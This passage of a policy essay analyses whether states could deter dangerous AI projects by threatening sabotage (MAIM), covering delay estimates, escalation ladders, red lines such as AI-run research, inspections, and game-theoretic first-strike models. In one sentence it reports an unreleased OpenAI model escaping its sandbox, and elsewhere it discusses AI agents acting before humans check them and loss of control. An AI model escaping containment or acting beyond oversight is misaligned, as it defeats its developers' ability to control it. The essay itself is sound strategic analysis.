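TrickBot's operators could rent new servers in hours. A frontier AI developer couldn't replace a damaged data centre so easily, but most cyber sabotage wouldn't destroy one. If the chips still work and the developer has kept a copy of its model, it is more like TrickBot's operators than like a uranium plant full of broken centrifuges.

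### Maschmeyer's trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a general explanation for these mixed results. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which an attacker turns someone else's system against its owner. The attacker has to find weaknesses the owner has missed and stay hidden until the moment of use. Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off between speed, intensity of effects and control. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn the system, and so either does less damage or makes more mistakes. One who wants a larger effect must reach further into the system, which raises the risk of discovery and unplanned consequences.

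His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people for up to six hours, after well over a year of preparation. A more ambitious attack on the grid a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. NotPetya, released in 2017, was fast and intense, but it spread far beyond Ukraine and caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate. Stuxnet was a slow and unusually careful operation, but it also spread beyond its target and had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010.

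The first difficulty for A is speed. The company will finish in six weeks, so if breaking in takes months, A must have broken in before it had any reason to think the run was dangerous. A state that wants this option has to break into many AI projects in advance, most of them harmless, and accept the risks of discovery that Buchanan described.

Sabotage is also hard to control. The company may train its model in a data centre that also serves hospitals or banks, which an attack could disrupt. Tampering with the training process might also change the model without stopping the run. The engineers already can't predict how their model will behave, and hidden interference would make it even less predictable. For safety, the run should fail openly so that nobody uses a damaged model. But an open failure would reveal the intrusion to the company and give B's government a reason to retaliate.

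AI might ease the trilemma by doing the slow preparatory work. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has designed an entire defensive team of AI agents and lets trained agents work on the Army's own networks under human supervision. The command's head said that none of them had yet strayed. Similar agents could make offensive preparation much faster, but they could also act before a person had time to check their actions, and the state would then gain speed by giving up control. AI developers will also have their own defensive agents, which will probably be very good.

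### How many days a disrupted run loses

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a run that stops unexpectedly can resume from the last undamaged copy. They lose the progress made since that copy, plus the time they need to find the cause and repair it.

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose A disrupts the run with six weeks left. The company loses the 3 days of progress made since its last saved copy and spends 21 days on investigation and repair. This 24-day delay means it finishes in 66 days rather than 42.

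The company then prepares for the next attempt. It saves protected copies more often, so that it would lose only half a day of progress, and rehearses its recovery until repairs take 5 days. The same attack would now delay it by 5.5 days, 77 per cent less than before.

Parallel projects shrink the gain in a different way. In the original case the nearest competitor was months behind. If another developer in B were only 10 days behind, it would finish its own equally dangerous model on day 52, whatever happened to the first company. As a formula:

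delay to B's first dangerous model = the smaller of (delay to the leading project) and (its lead over the next project)

| Situation | Progress lost | Investigation and repair | Delay to the company | Delay to B's first dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, next developer months behind | 3 days | 21 days | 24 days | 24 days |
| Hardened, next developer months behind | 0.5 days | 5 days | 5.5 days | 5.5 days |
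| Unprepared, next developer 10 days behind | 3 days | 21 days | 24 days | 10 days |

Every row is for a successful attack. If the attack had a 50% chance of failing, the average gain in the first row would be 12 days, and a failed attempt might still prompt the company to harden its systems. Delaney's standard for effective sabotage is a delay of six months. A would need eight successful attacks at 24 days each to reach it, or more than thirty at 5.5 days.

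The investigation takes up most of the 24 days, and its length depends partly on how cautious the developer is. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A developer willing to do that would probably also pause for a suspected intruder. The managers in B, who have already overruled their engineers, might accept the risk and restart from the last saved copy within two days. Sabotage would then delay careful developers more than reckless ones, which is the opposite of what A wants.

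Managers might also make up the lost time by cancelling safety tests. If they cut three weeks of planned tests after a 24-day disruption, they would release the model only three days late.

### From a delayed run to a delayed danger

Even a long delay to one training run may do little to postpone dangerous AI. Anthropic's six-week delay is comparable because it affected one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) while the company's other research continued. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project used modelling to estimate that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he and his colleagues think that estimate is slightly too low.

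That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The same proportion of the 24 days in the illustration would give A between one and two days. The ratio comes from a model of one American company and may not hold for a Chinese or an invented one, but there is a good reason for it to be low. While a run is on hold, other developers carry on as before, and researchers waiting for the run can keep looking for better methods and testing them on smaller models. They can then use what they have learned when the run starts.

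In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei described the same six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is considering a company's position in the race, while Lifland is considering when somebody will build a dangerous system. A six-week delay can make a company lose its place but barely change that date. This might satisfy a government that wants to hold back a rival, but the safety case depends on delaying the dangerous system itself.

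Interrupting research has a much greater effect than interrupting a run. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They consider this disappointing and explain that researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Both delays are still far longer than the 2 or 3 days gained by interrupting a run. The wait applies to every new model, so it repeatedly slows work on the next one. A saboteur would have to interrupt a developer's research repeatedly to achieve a similar delay, and the developer's staff would learn from each attack.

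Disrupting a whole country's AI development could also cause a delay longer than the 2 to 3 days. If A stopped every large AI data centre in B for 24 days, researchers couldn't move their experiments to other machines, and no other developer in B could overtake a stalled one. The delay to dangerous capabilities in B might then approach the full 24 days. But an operation on that scale would need access to dozens of networks at once. By Maschmeyer's reasoning, it would also be slow to prepare and hard to control. B's government would be far more likely to treat it as an act of war. If A's own developers kept working, the world would still reach a dangerous system on A's schedule.

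A day of delay caused by sabotage is probably also worth less than one the developer chooses. Anthropic delayed its run to improve its security and alignment, whereas a sabotaged company spends the time looking for an intruder. Its safety staff may lose access to the same computers as everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes, but overall rejects, a common argument for racing that alignment researchers need ever more capable models to study and to help with their work. To the extent this is true, stopping the models also slows the research that would make them safe.

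### Can sabotage hold a project back for long?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Delaney and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, argues that cyberattacks alone may not stop AI development, that a state can rebuild even a destroyed data centre, and that a developer can move its training elsewhere. They expect sabotage to become harder as developers learn to spread training across many sites, and they think a determined military project could put its computers underground. The attacker also has to find a new way in each time, as the victim gets better at surviving attacks.

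In a reply below the article, a defender of MAIM accepted that AI sabotage is less dependable than nuclear retaliation but argued that it doesn't need to be permanent. The most dangerous step, handing AI research over to thousands of AI systems, would probably take months and need a vast concentration of computers. A state could notice and disrupt it while it was under way. Progress would be so fast by then that even a short interruption could make a large difference to which country was ahead.

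This is a good argument about the balance of power but a weaker one about safety. If AI research were running at ten times its normal speed, a 24-day interruption would deprive the developer of about eight months of progress at normal speed. But people trying to understand the systems or negotiate a halt would still have only 24 days to do so.

Supporters of persistent engagement could add that sabotage slows a project even when no attack succeeds, because a developer that expects intruders has to take time to vet its staff, isolate its computers and check its results. Anthropic's delay is some evidence for this, since one of the two main reasons for the delay was to better protect its model's weights. But six weeks of security work also makes a project harder to spy on and sabotage next time.

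The best reply to Wildeford is that a delay only has to last until something else can take over. Sanger reported that one American motive for Stuxnet was to persuade Israel that there was an alternative to bombing Iran. Iran accepted limits on its enrichment in 2015, after years of sanctions and talks, and a defender of sabotage can fairly argue that it helped to keep the peace until then, even if it delayed Iran by only a few months. The limits didn't last, and American bombers struck Natanz in 2025. The diplomats had about five years between the discovery of Stuxnet and the agreement, while A's diplomats may have only 24 days if A sabotages the training run in B.

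## Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

A 24-day delay is a small gain for breaking into a foreign company's network and perhaps provoking its government. A threat might achieve more. If the managers in B had believed from the start that A would ruin any run like this one, they might never have begun it, and A would not have had to attack. Supporters of MAIM hope that rival states can restrain one another in this way.

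### How MAIM would work

A foreign AI project threatens other states whether its developers keep control of the AI or lose it, so a rival government has reason to stop the project even without knowing which will happen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect each major power to threaten sabotage and to fear it in return, which would deter them all from openly seeking dominance. They compare this with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

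MAIM is one part of a larger strategy. Mazarr explains that the other two are nonproliferation, which aims to prevent the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and AI capabilities, and competitiveness, which means making sure nobody else reaches superintelligence first. Competitiveness is in tension with MAIM because a state working hard not to fall behind can look much like one seeking dominance.

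Spying comes first on the escalation ladder because it helps a state judge whether it has anything to fear. Covert sabotage follows, perhaps in a form the developer mistakes for an ordinary fault, then open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's David Abecassis tests the proposal against deterrence theory and sees two advantages in escalating gradually. The rival gets several chances to back down, and an attacker unsure whether mild measures will work can try them before harsher ones.

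Attacks at the top of the ladder, on a port or an air base, can only be punishment because they leave the project running, whereas wrecking a training run or a data centre is denial because it makes the project fail. Delaney imagines China climbing the ladder against the United States, and extends it to assassinations of AI researchers and nuclear explosions high above the country, though he thinks these are far less likely than cyberattacks.

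Much of the proposal concerns preventing escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on which kinds of AI development would prompt which kinds of sabotage, to keep discussing and revising those limits, and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. They also want inspections. Delaney mentions building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but a more stable one would include verification and enforcement. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to something more dependable.

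The three originators present MAIM as a description of how states will behave, not as a call to bomb data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out the idea for general readers, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime". But the article also advises that the United States "must make clear" to its rivals where it stands on destabilising AI projects, which is advice about issuing threats. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival handed the engineering of its next AI systems entirely to a huge fleet of AIs, though they name no existing project that a state should attack. The originators can fairly deny that they are urging attacks now, but to keep the threat credible they must want some state to be ready to carry it out.

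### Drawing a red line

A threat of sabotage deters a state only under certain conditions:

1. Both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack.
2. The threatening state can detect it.
3. The attack would do enough damage to outweigh the prize.
4. The threatening state would go through with it, despite the risk to itself.
5. A state that holds back can expect to be left alone.

The first four condense most of a seven-point checklist in MIRI's analysis. The fifth does not appear there, but it is needed because a threat gives a rival no reason to stop if the attack will come anyway.

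Hendrycks's main example of a red line is what he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. This is a sensible choice from a safety point of view, because they think it is the most likely route to one country's dominance and also a likely route to loss of control. A state could therefore threaten to disrupt it without deciding which it feared more.

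MIRI's analysis objects that this line is about as late as one could be drawn. It is also easy to approach gradually. Nobody minds if an AI system writes programs for human researchers, and a developer could then let it design its successor with slightly less supervision each month. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step is too small to justify a fight. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that AI is arguably already starting to speed up its own development, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If they are right, developers have already taken the first steps, and no state is known to have responded with sabotage.

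Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, would catch ordinary commercial products, because a model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a finished model considerably with further training or better tools. A foreign government would have to make the same predictions from the outside.

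Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the US power grid. Delaney similarly argues that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

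In both examples, the provocation, a power cut or an intruding aircraft, happens at a particular moment and the victim knows about it. The number of people supervising AI research can fall slowly, and outsiders may never learn of it. A developer's government would have to guess what would provoke an attack and also whether the developer had already done it. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to critics who demand precision, but a weaker one to salami slicing. They suggest that a rival would learn from early, mild sabotage that it had crossed a line. It might, but by then the threat would have failed once to deter it.

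### Inspections and the circular threat

Detection is a weak point for the reasons Arnold gives, and MIRI also argues that the proposed remedy is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a state could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. But a state that needs inspections to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones can't credibly threaten to attack only the dangerous ones. It could threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unconnected with AI, but MIRI calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

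Hendrycks and Khoja think this problem could be solved over time, because fear of sabotage would give governments the strong reason they need to build inspection systems quickly. This is plausible if the early demands are modest. A state can find large data centres by satellite, and it could ask to inspect the biggest without first knowing what was inside. But this approach would not help officials in A, who have weeks rather than years.

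### What the deterred state stands to lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic difficulty in a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its AI programme if it gives in to the threat and loses much the same thing if it refuses and is attacked, so it might as well refuse and hope to avoid an attack.

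A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates the problem. Suppose that a government would have to spend another $100 billion to finish a project, and that it values success at $10 trillion. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. A government that simply weighs gains against losses will hold back only if

(1 − *s*) × value of success < remaining cost + punishment

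*s* has to exceed 99 per cent if there is no punishment, but only 59 per cent if the government also expects to suffer $4 trillion of damage elsewhere for trying.

Real leaders don't decide like this. MIRI's analysis notes that many dislike risk and might refuse to stake a fortune on a project that would probably fail. Fear of a rival could instead push them to take the gamble. But the larger the prize, the less sabotage alone will deter, and Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the prize as nearly unlimited. MAIM would then have to rely on threats of punishment. According to MIRI's analysis, this is a serious defect because credible threats of denial are usually more stable and less likely to escalate.

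Sabotage that reliable seems out of reach. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis draws on two tabletop exercises in which players representing the two countries commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects, but he had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted them. He admits the sample is limited, and the outcome of such a game depends heavily on its designers' assumptions.

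Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to attract an attack. Critics give this second effect too little weight. A developer may be able to choose between keeping people in charge of its research and handing the work to AI systems. If only the second choice invites sabotage, taking that risk would gain the developer only a faster route to superintelligence, since it could still get there with people in charge. A moderately reliable threat might then be enough to make both countries more careful as they continue building AI.

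They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, much longer than any delay from disrupting a single run. Delaney describes how China could deny the United States the use of its AI models without delaying their development. China could tamper with the models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to trust them in a war. A false claim might do some good by discouraging generals from relying on AI, without making the models less predictable as real tampering would.

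### Whether anyone would carry it out

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could deter the sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering sabotage of an American AI project would have to take that into account. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that ambiguous deterrence works. If it does, it should also protect American data centres from China, and MAIM would lose the Chinese half of its mutual threat.

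Mazarr and his colleagues add that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack. Because sabotage has to come before then, the threat is less credible when the rival is close to superintelligence, which is also when the attacker would be most frightened.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that China would actually sabotage American AI if it otherwise expected to lose nearly all its power. Governments have often run great risks to keep their independence, but missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside normal international conduct, and Chinese leaders may hope to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid being dominated. He also gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but Washington may think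 China is bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes. They say nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also reject the RAND commentary's description of threats to sabotage AI as "unilateral and coercive", because they consider such threats self-defence against a rival whose bid for total power is itself the act of aggression.

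That argument works best against a government openly seeking dominance. The company in B is trying to beat a commercial competitor, and its government may not even know about the run. Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but acknowledges that private American companies make many of the key decisions. A threat addressed to B's government restrains the company's managers only if the government believes it, passes it on and can make them obey. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that MAIM works only if the relevant decision-makers already believe in it, and that in a nuclear crisis there is always somebody who hasn't heard the threat.

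### Promising not to attack

A state will give in to a threat only if it believes that doing so will keep it safe. Suppose the government in the calculation above thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of suffering the $4 trillion punishment even if it abandons its project. Only half of the punishment then counts as a reason to stop, so sabotage would have to succeed more than 79 per cent of the time to deter the government, rather than 59 per cent.

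It would also want to know that its rival was stopping. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be easier to deal with if China accepted limits on itself. Longer-term promises are harder to believe. The United States could promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but once it had such a system, nobody could enforce the promise. Delaney suggests writing the promise into the rules that govern how American AI systems behave, but doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint.

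Mazarr would begin with mutual promises of restraint instead of threats, but grants that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on inspections, which could show that a rival had stopped. But inspections can't show what a rival would do with superintelligence, and MAIM is based on the premise that no state will trust another with it.

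An understanding between the two leaders would also leave out everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM has any of them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons mostly unhelpful because nuclear deterrence has itself survived considerable strain on its assumptions. They also say critics mistake MAIM for a threat of retaliation.

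| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | How far Hendrycks and Khoja's replies meet the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress towards a dangerous system | Partly: ambiguous threats can deter, but salami slicing remains |
| Visibility | The victim can see missiles coming | Outsiders may miss the progress or misjudge it | Partly: inspections might help later |
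| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Covert attacks may be hard to trace | Yes, for denial: an anonymous attack still ruins the project |
| Surviving a first strike | Submarines and other forces can still retaliate | Nobody knows what forces would survive an AI-enabled attack | Yes: sabotage comes before the rival succeeds |
| Reliability | Retaliation would almost certainly devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project | Partly: delay and extra cost may change a rival's choices |
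| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI system may escape its operators | They share the worry, which is one of their reasons for deterrence |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have adopted the idea | Partly: they expect norms to change |

Proponents' best point is that a developer has reason not to start a training run it expects someone to ruin, even if it will never learn who did it. This doesn't extend to the most severe steps on the escalation ladder, because a government learns nothing from punishment if it doesn't know what the punishment was for, and a government that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country.

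The difference in timing is harder to dismiss. Under MAD a state could wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, and waiting too long could be fatal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws this contrast formally. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. He quotes the RAND commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

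How much this matters depends partly on whether nuclear weapons would still protect a country that lost the AI race. Delaney doubts that a superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, and Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon does too, because countermeasures could thwart the attempt. If Delaney and Fearon are right, a country that expects to lose has less reason to attack early, because it could still retaliate after losing. Nuclear weapons wouldn't prevent a loss of control over AI, though, because the threat of retaliation can't deter an accident.

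Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat of attack also failed to persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and the United States ended up bombing Natanz. The comparison supports the claim that states will sabotage programmes they fear, but it is poor evidence that threatening sabotage keeps the peace.

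### The security window

A government that wanted to preserve MAIM would have to protect its own AI projects well enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so well that a rival state could no longer credibly threaten to sabotage them. Barnett and Scher identify a narrow window between these two levels of security.

Governments can generally break into networks that would defeat most criminals, so there is a window in which a developer's security keeps out most criminals but still allows a rival government to sabotage its work. But a developer can't choose who discovers a weakness, and an opening that would let China interrupt a training run might also let a thief copy the model. The window could narrow if AI gave criminals hacking abilities that only governments have now. It could also close if companies, which have strong commercial reasons to protect their secrets, made their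 networks too secure for governments to sabotage. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want American developers to stop short of the highest level of security. Anthropic delayed its training run for security work that moves it closer to the window's upper limit.

States have left themselves vulnerable on purpose before. Barnett and Scher cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. But leaving an AI project undefended carries an additional risk, because terrorists or anyone else able to break in could steal a dangerous model, whereas leaving cities undefended against missiles exposed the superpowers only to each other.

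Barnett and Scher also suggest ways to keep a rival's project within reach without leaving it open to thieves. Their central idea is breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Deterrence can work only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

In a hypothetical case, a government that needed 30 days to notice a forbidden project, 20 to decide what to do and 15 to disrupt it could stop a project that needed six months, but not one that needed 50 days. Agreed monitoring would shorten the time to detect. Dismantling data centres or chip factories would lengthen breakout time, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 reduced the number of warships by having countries destroy some of theirs. Both measures require cooperation, and two states able to agree on them would be relying on more than MAIM's threat of sabotage.

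Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of threatened sabotage (MAIM) and in an American race for dominance. They rate the risk of loss of control as middling under MAIM and high in the race, because they expect MAIM to slow AI development. But they warn that even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek dominance over each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

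### When only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that frontier projects will become too secure for spying and cyber sabotage to work. Governments will probably protect these projects more heavily as the stakes grow, and developers may be able to use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. If projects become that secure, a government that suspects a dangerous one must either do nothing or fire missiles at another country's data centre.

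They imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system at a particular site, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government fires on the site and risks a nuclear war. This danger would arise if a single frightened state found that its own hackers weren't good enough, even if some projects could still be hacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that a developer would lose ground to competitors. This is a good reason to expect the window to stay open for a while. They also argue that a state which hardened its projects, refused to negotiate and ignored milder acts of sabotage would have confirmed its belligerent intentions, and that others could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". This argument is more troubling, because a careful developer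 also hardens its network to prevent theft and perhaps to contain its own models. If rivals treat strong security as a sign of aggression, they will discourage precautions that safety requires.

Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that no one could hope to destroy it. That would make a surprise attack less tempting, which gives anyone who mainly fears war good reason to side with him. But it would also protect a reckless project from the only outsiders who could stop it, so anyone who mainly fears loss of control would be giving up a possible, though dangerous, way to prevent it.

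Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, because they think it might hold back the most advanced systems long enough for researchers to improve safety. They think an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say whether deterrence or a race carries more risk. They expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. They also worry that states locked in mutual threats would build AI systems to prevail over an adversary, which would encourage the power-seeking that makes loss of control likely.

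MIRI's analysis proposes threatening sabotage much earlier, to stop rivals from making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can watch for both more easily than they can judge how a company supervises its AI researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better transparency could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. However, an early line restricts careful developers as well as reckless ones, and delays some of the benefits of AI for everyone. Under such a rule, the company in B would have faced A's threat before it installed its chips and before its engineers had anything to fear.

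## Whether the capability speeds up racing and invites first strikes

Suppose A adopts the earlier line and announces that it will disrupt any foreign project that gathers too many advanced chips. A's officials regard this as a safety measure. Officials in B see a rival that has prepared to cripple their AI industry while its own companies keep building, and they have to plan for the possibility that holding B back was A's purpose all along.

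### A safety measure seen from abroad

The security dilemma applies to A's whole capability as well as to the single implant that B's security staff might find. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Tools for sabotaging AI projects meet the second condition almost perfectly, because access that would let A stop a reckless training run would also let it stop a careful one that was about to overtake A's companies.

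If B expects A to attack as a project nears success, it has reason to hurry and finish before A is ready. It can also fund a second and a third project in case A wrecks the first, which leaves the world with three dangerous projects instead of one. Or it can attack A's projects in return. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the further behind China thinks it is, the greater its incentive for sabotage. If so, an American operation that set China back would also give it more reason to retaliate.

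Iraq provides some evidence that an attack can make a government more determined to build what was attacked. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to build one, and that after the raid Saddam Hussein's government began a secret and much more serious weapons programme. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. But an AI developer would probably recover much faster than Iraq did, so the added determination could soon outweigh the damage.

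The company in B was racing a competitor before A did anything, so a threat may not make its managers hurry much more. B's government could change its behavior more, because it had either not heard of the training run or chosen to leave it alone. An attack might convince the government that the project was a national asset. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will ever reach it. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese developer, those doubters would have good evidence that Washington believes language models will reach superintelligence.

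In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. This might be true if most of the danger came from uncertainty about what AGI can do, because a faster race would end that uncertainty sooner. But it would also leave less time to make the systems safe.

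A could best reassure B by holding its own companies to the same limit on chips. If A exempted them, B would be right to doubt that safety was the reason for the limit.

### From mutual sabotage to a problem of trust

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of games between the United States and China to model how two governments might end up sabotaging each other even though both would prefer not to. In the first game, each country chooses only once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither country can then gain by changing only its own choice.

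The following payoffs are invented to show why. In each cell A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by sabotaging. If B sabotages, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by sabotaging. Whatever B does, A does better by sabotaging, and B can reason the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

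Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Repeated play usually discourages betrayal because players can punish it later, but after a breakthrough the betrayed side might no longer have the power to do so.

Root's last version includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which can create the conditions for cooperation. Suppose any sabotage in the invented game lowers each side's payoff by 2, because it makes developers more secretive and hasty and so makes a catastrophe more likely.

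| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A sabotages** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now A does best by doing the same as B, whether that is holding back or sabotaging. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argues that it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

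Suppose A puts that chance at 60 per cent, then finds one of B's implants in a cloud service that A's developers use and lowers its estimate to 40 per cent. A's best choice switches from restraint to sabotage, even though its goals haven't changed and B may have planted the implant only to read A's safety tests.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing count against it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. On those assumptions, China would rationally regard an American project as a threat to its existence, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* also argues.

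*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. The National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia (NIPP, 2026) instead expects that AI regulation, especially on China's terms, would do little to tame the rivalry and would probably hurt the United States more than China. Much of this disagreement is about whether China would keep its side of a bargain. A payoff table shows how much depends on China's compliance, but it can't establish whether China would comply.

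### When a first strike pays

A better weapon can make a state readier to attack. David Tan shows this for a nuclear standoff in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a simple comparison between striking first and waiting. Waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero. The expected value of striking is

πV − (1 − π)D − I

where *V* is the value of a successful strike, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of mounting the attack. Setting this equal to zero gives the smallest prize that would justify a strike:

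V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

The table uses invented values, with *I* equal to 1.

| Chance of success (π) | V* when D = 10 | V* when D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

If retaliation would do 10 units of harm, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the prize needed to justify a first strike from 12 to about 2.2. Doubling the harm would then raise the threshold only to 3.3. The prospect of a terrible war therefore deters a state much less once it believes it can avoid retaliation.

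For an attack on an AI project, π would be the chance of disabling the project without suffering serious retaliation. The agency that builds the capability exists to raise that chance. Each improvement makes an attack more attractive to A in a crisis, and B's officials, who can make the same calculation, have more reason to act before A does.

Tan's formula treats waiting as harmless. A frightened state does not see it that way. If it expects to lose an amount *W* by letting its rival continue, the threshold becomes

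V* = (I + (1 − π)D − W) ÷ π

The state will attack once *W*, its expected loss from waiting, exceeds *I* + (1 − π)*D*, even if success brings no benefit beyond avoiding that loss. If *I* is 1 and retaliation would inflict a loss (*D*) of 10, the threshold is 6 for a weapon that works half the time and 2 for one that works nine times in ten. A more capable state will therefore start a preventive war over a much smaller expected loss.

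### When both sides share the catastrophe

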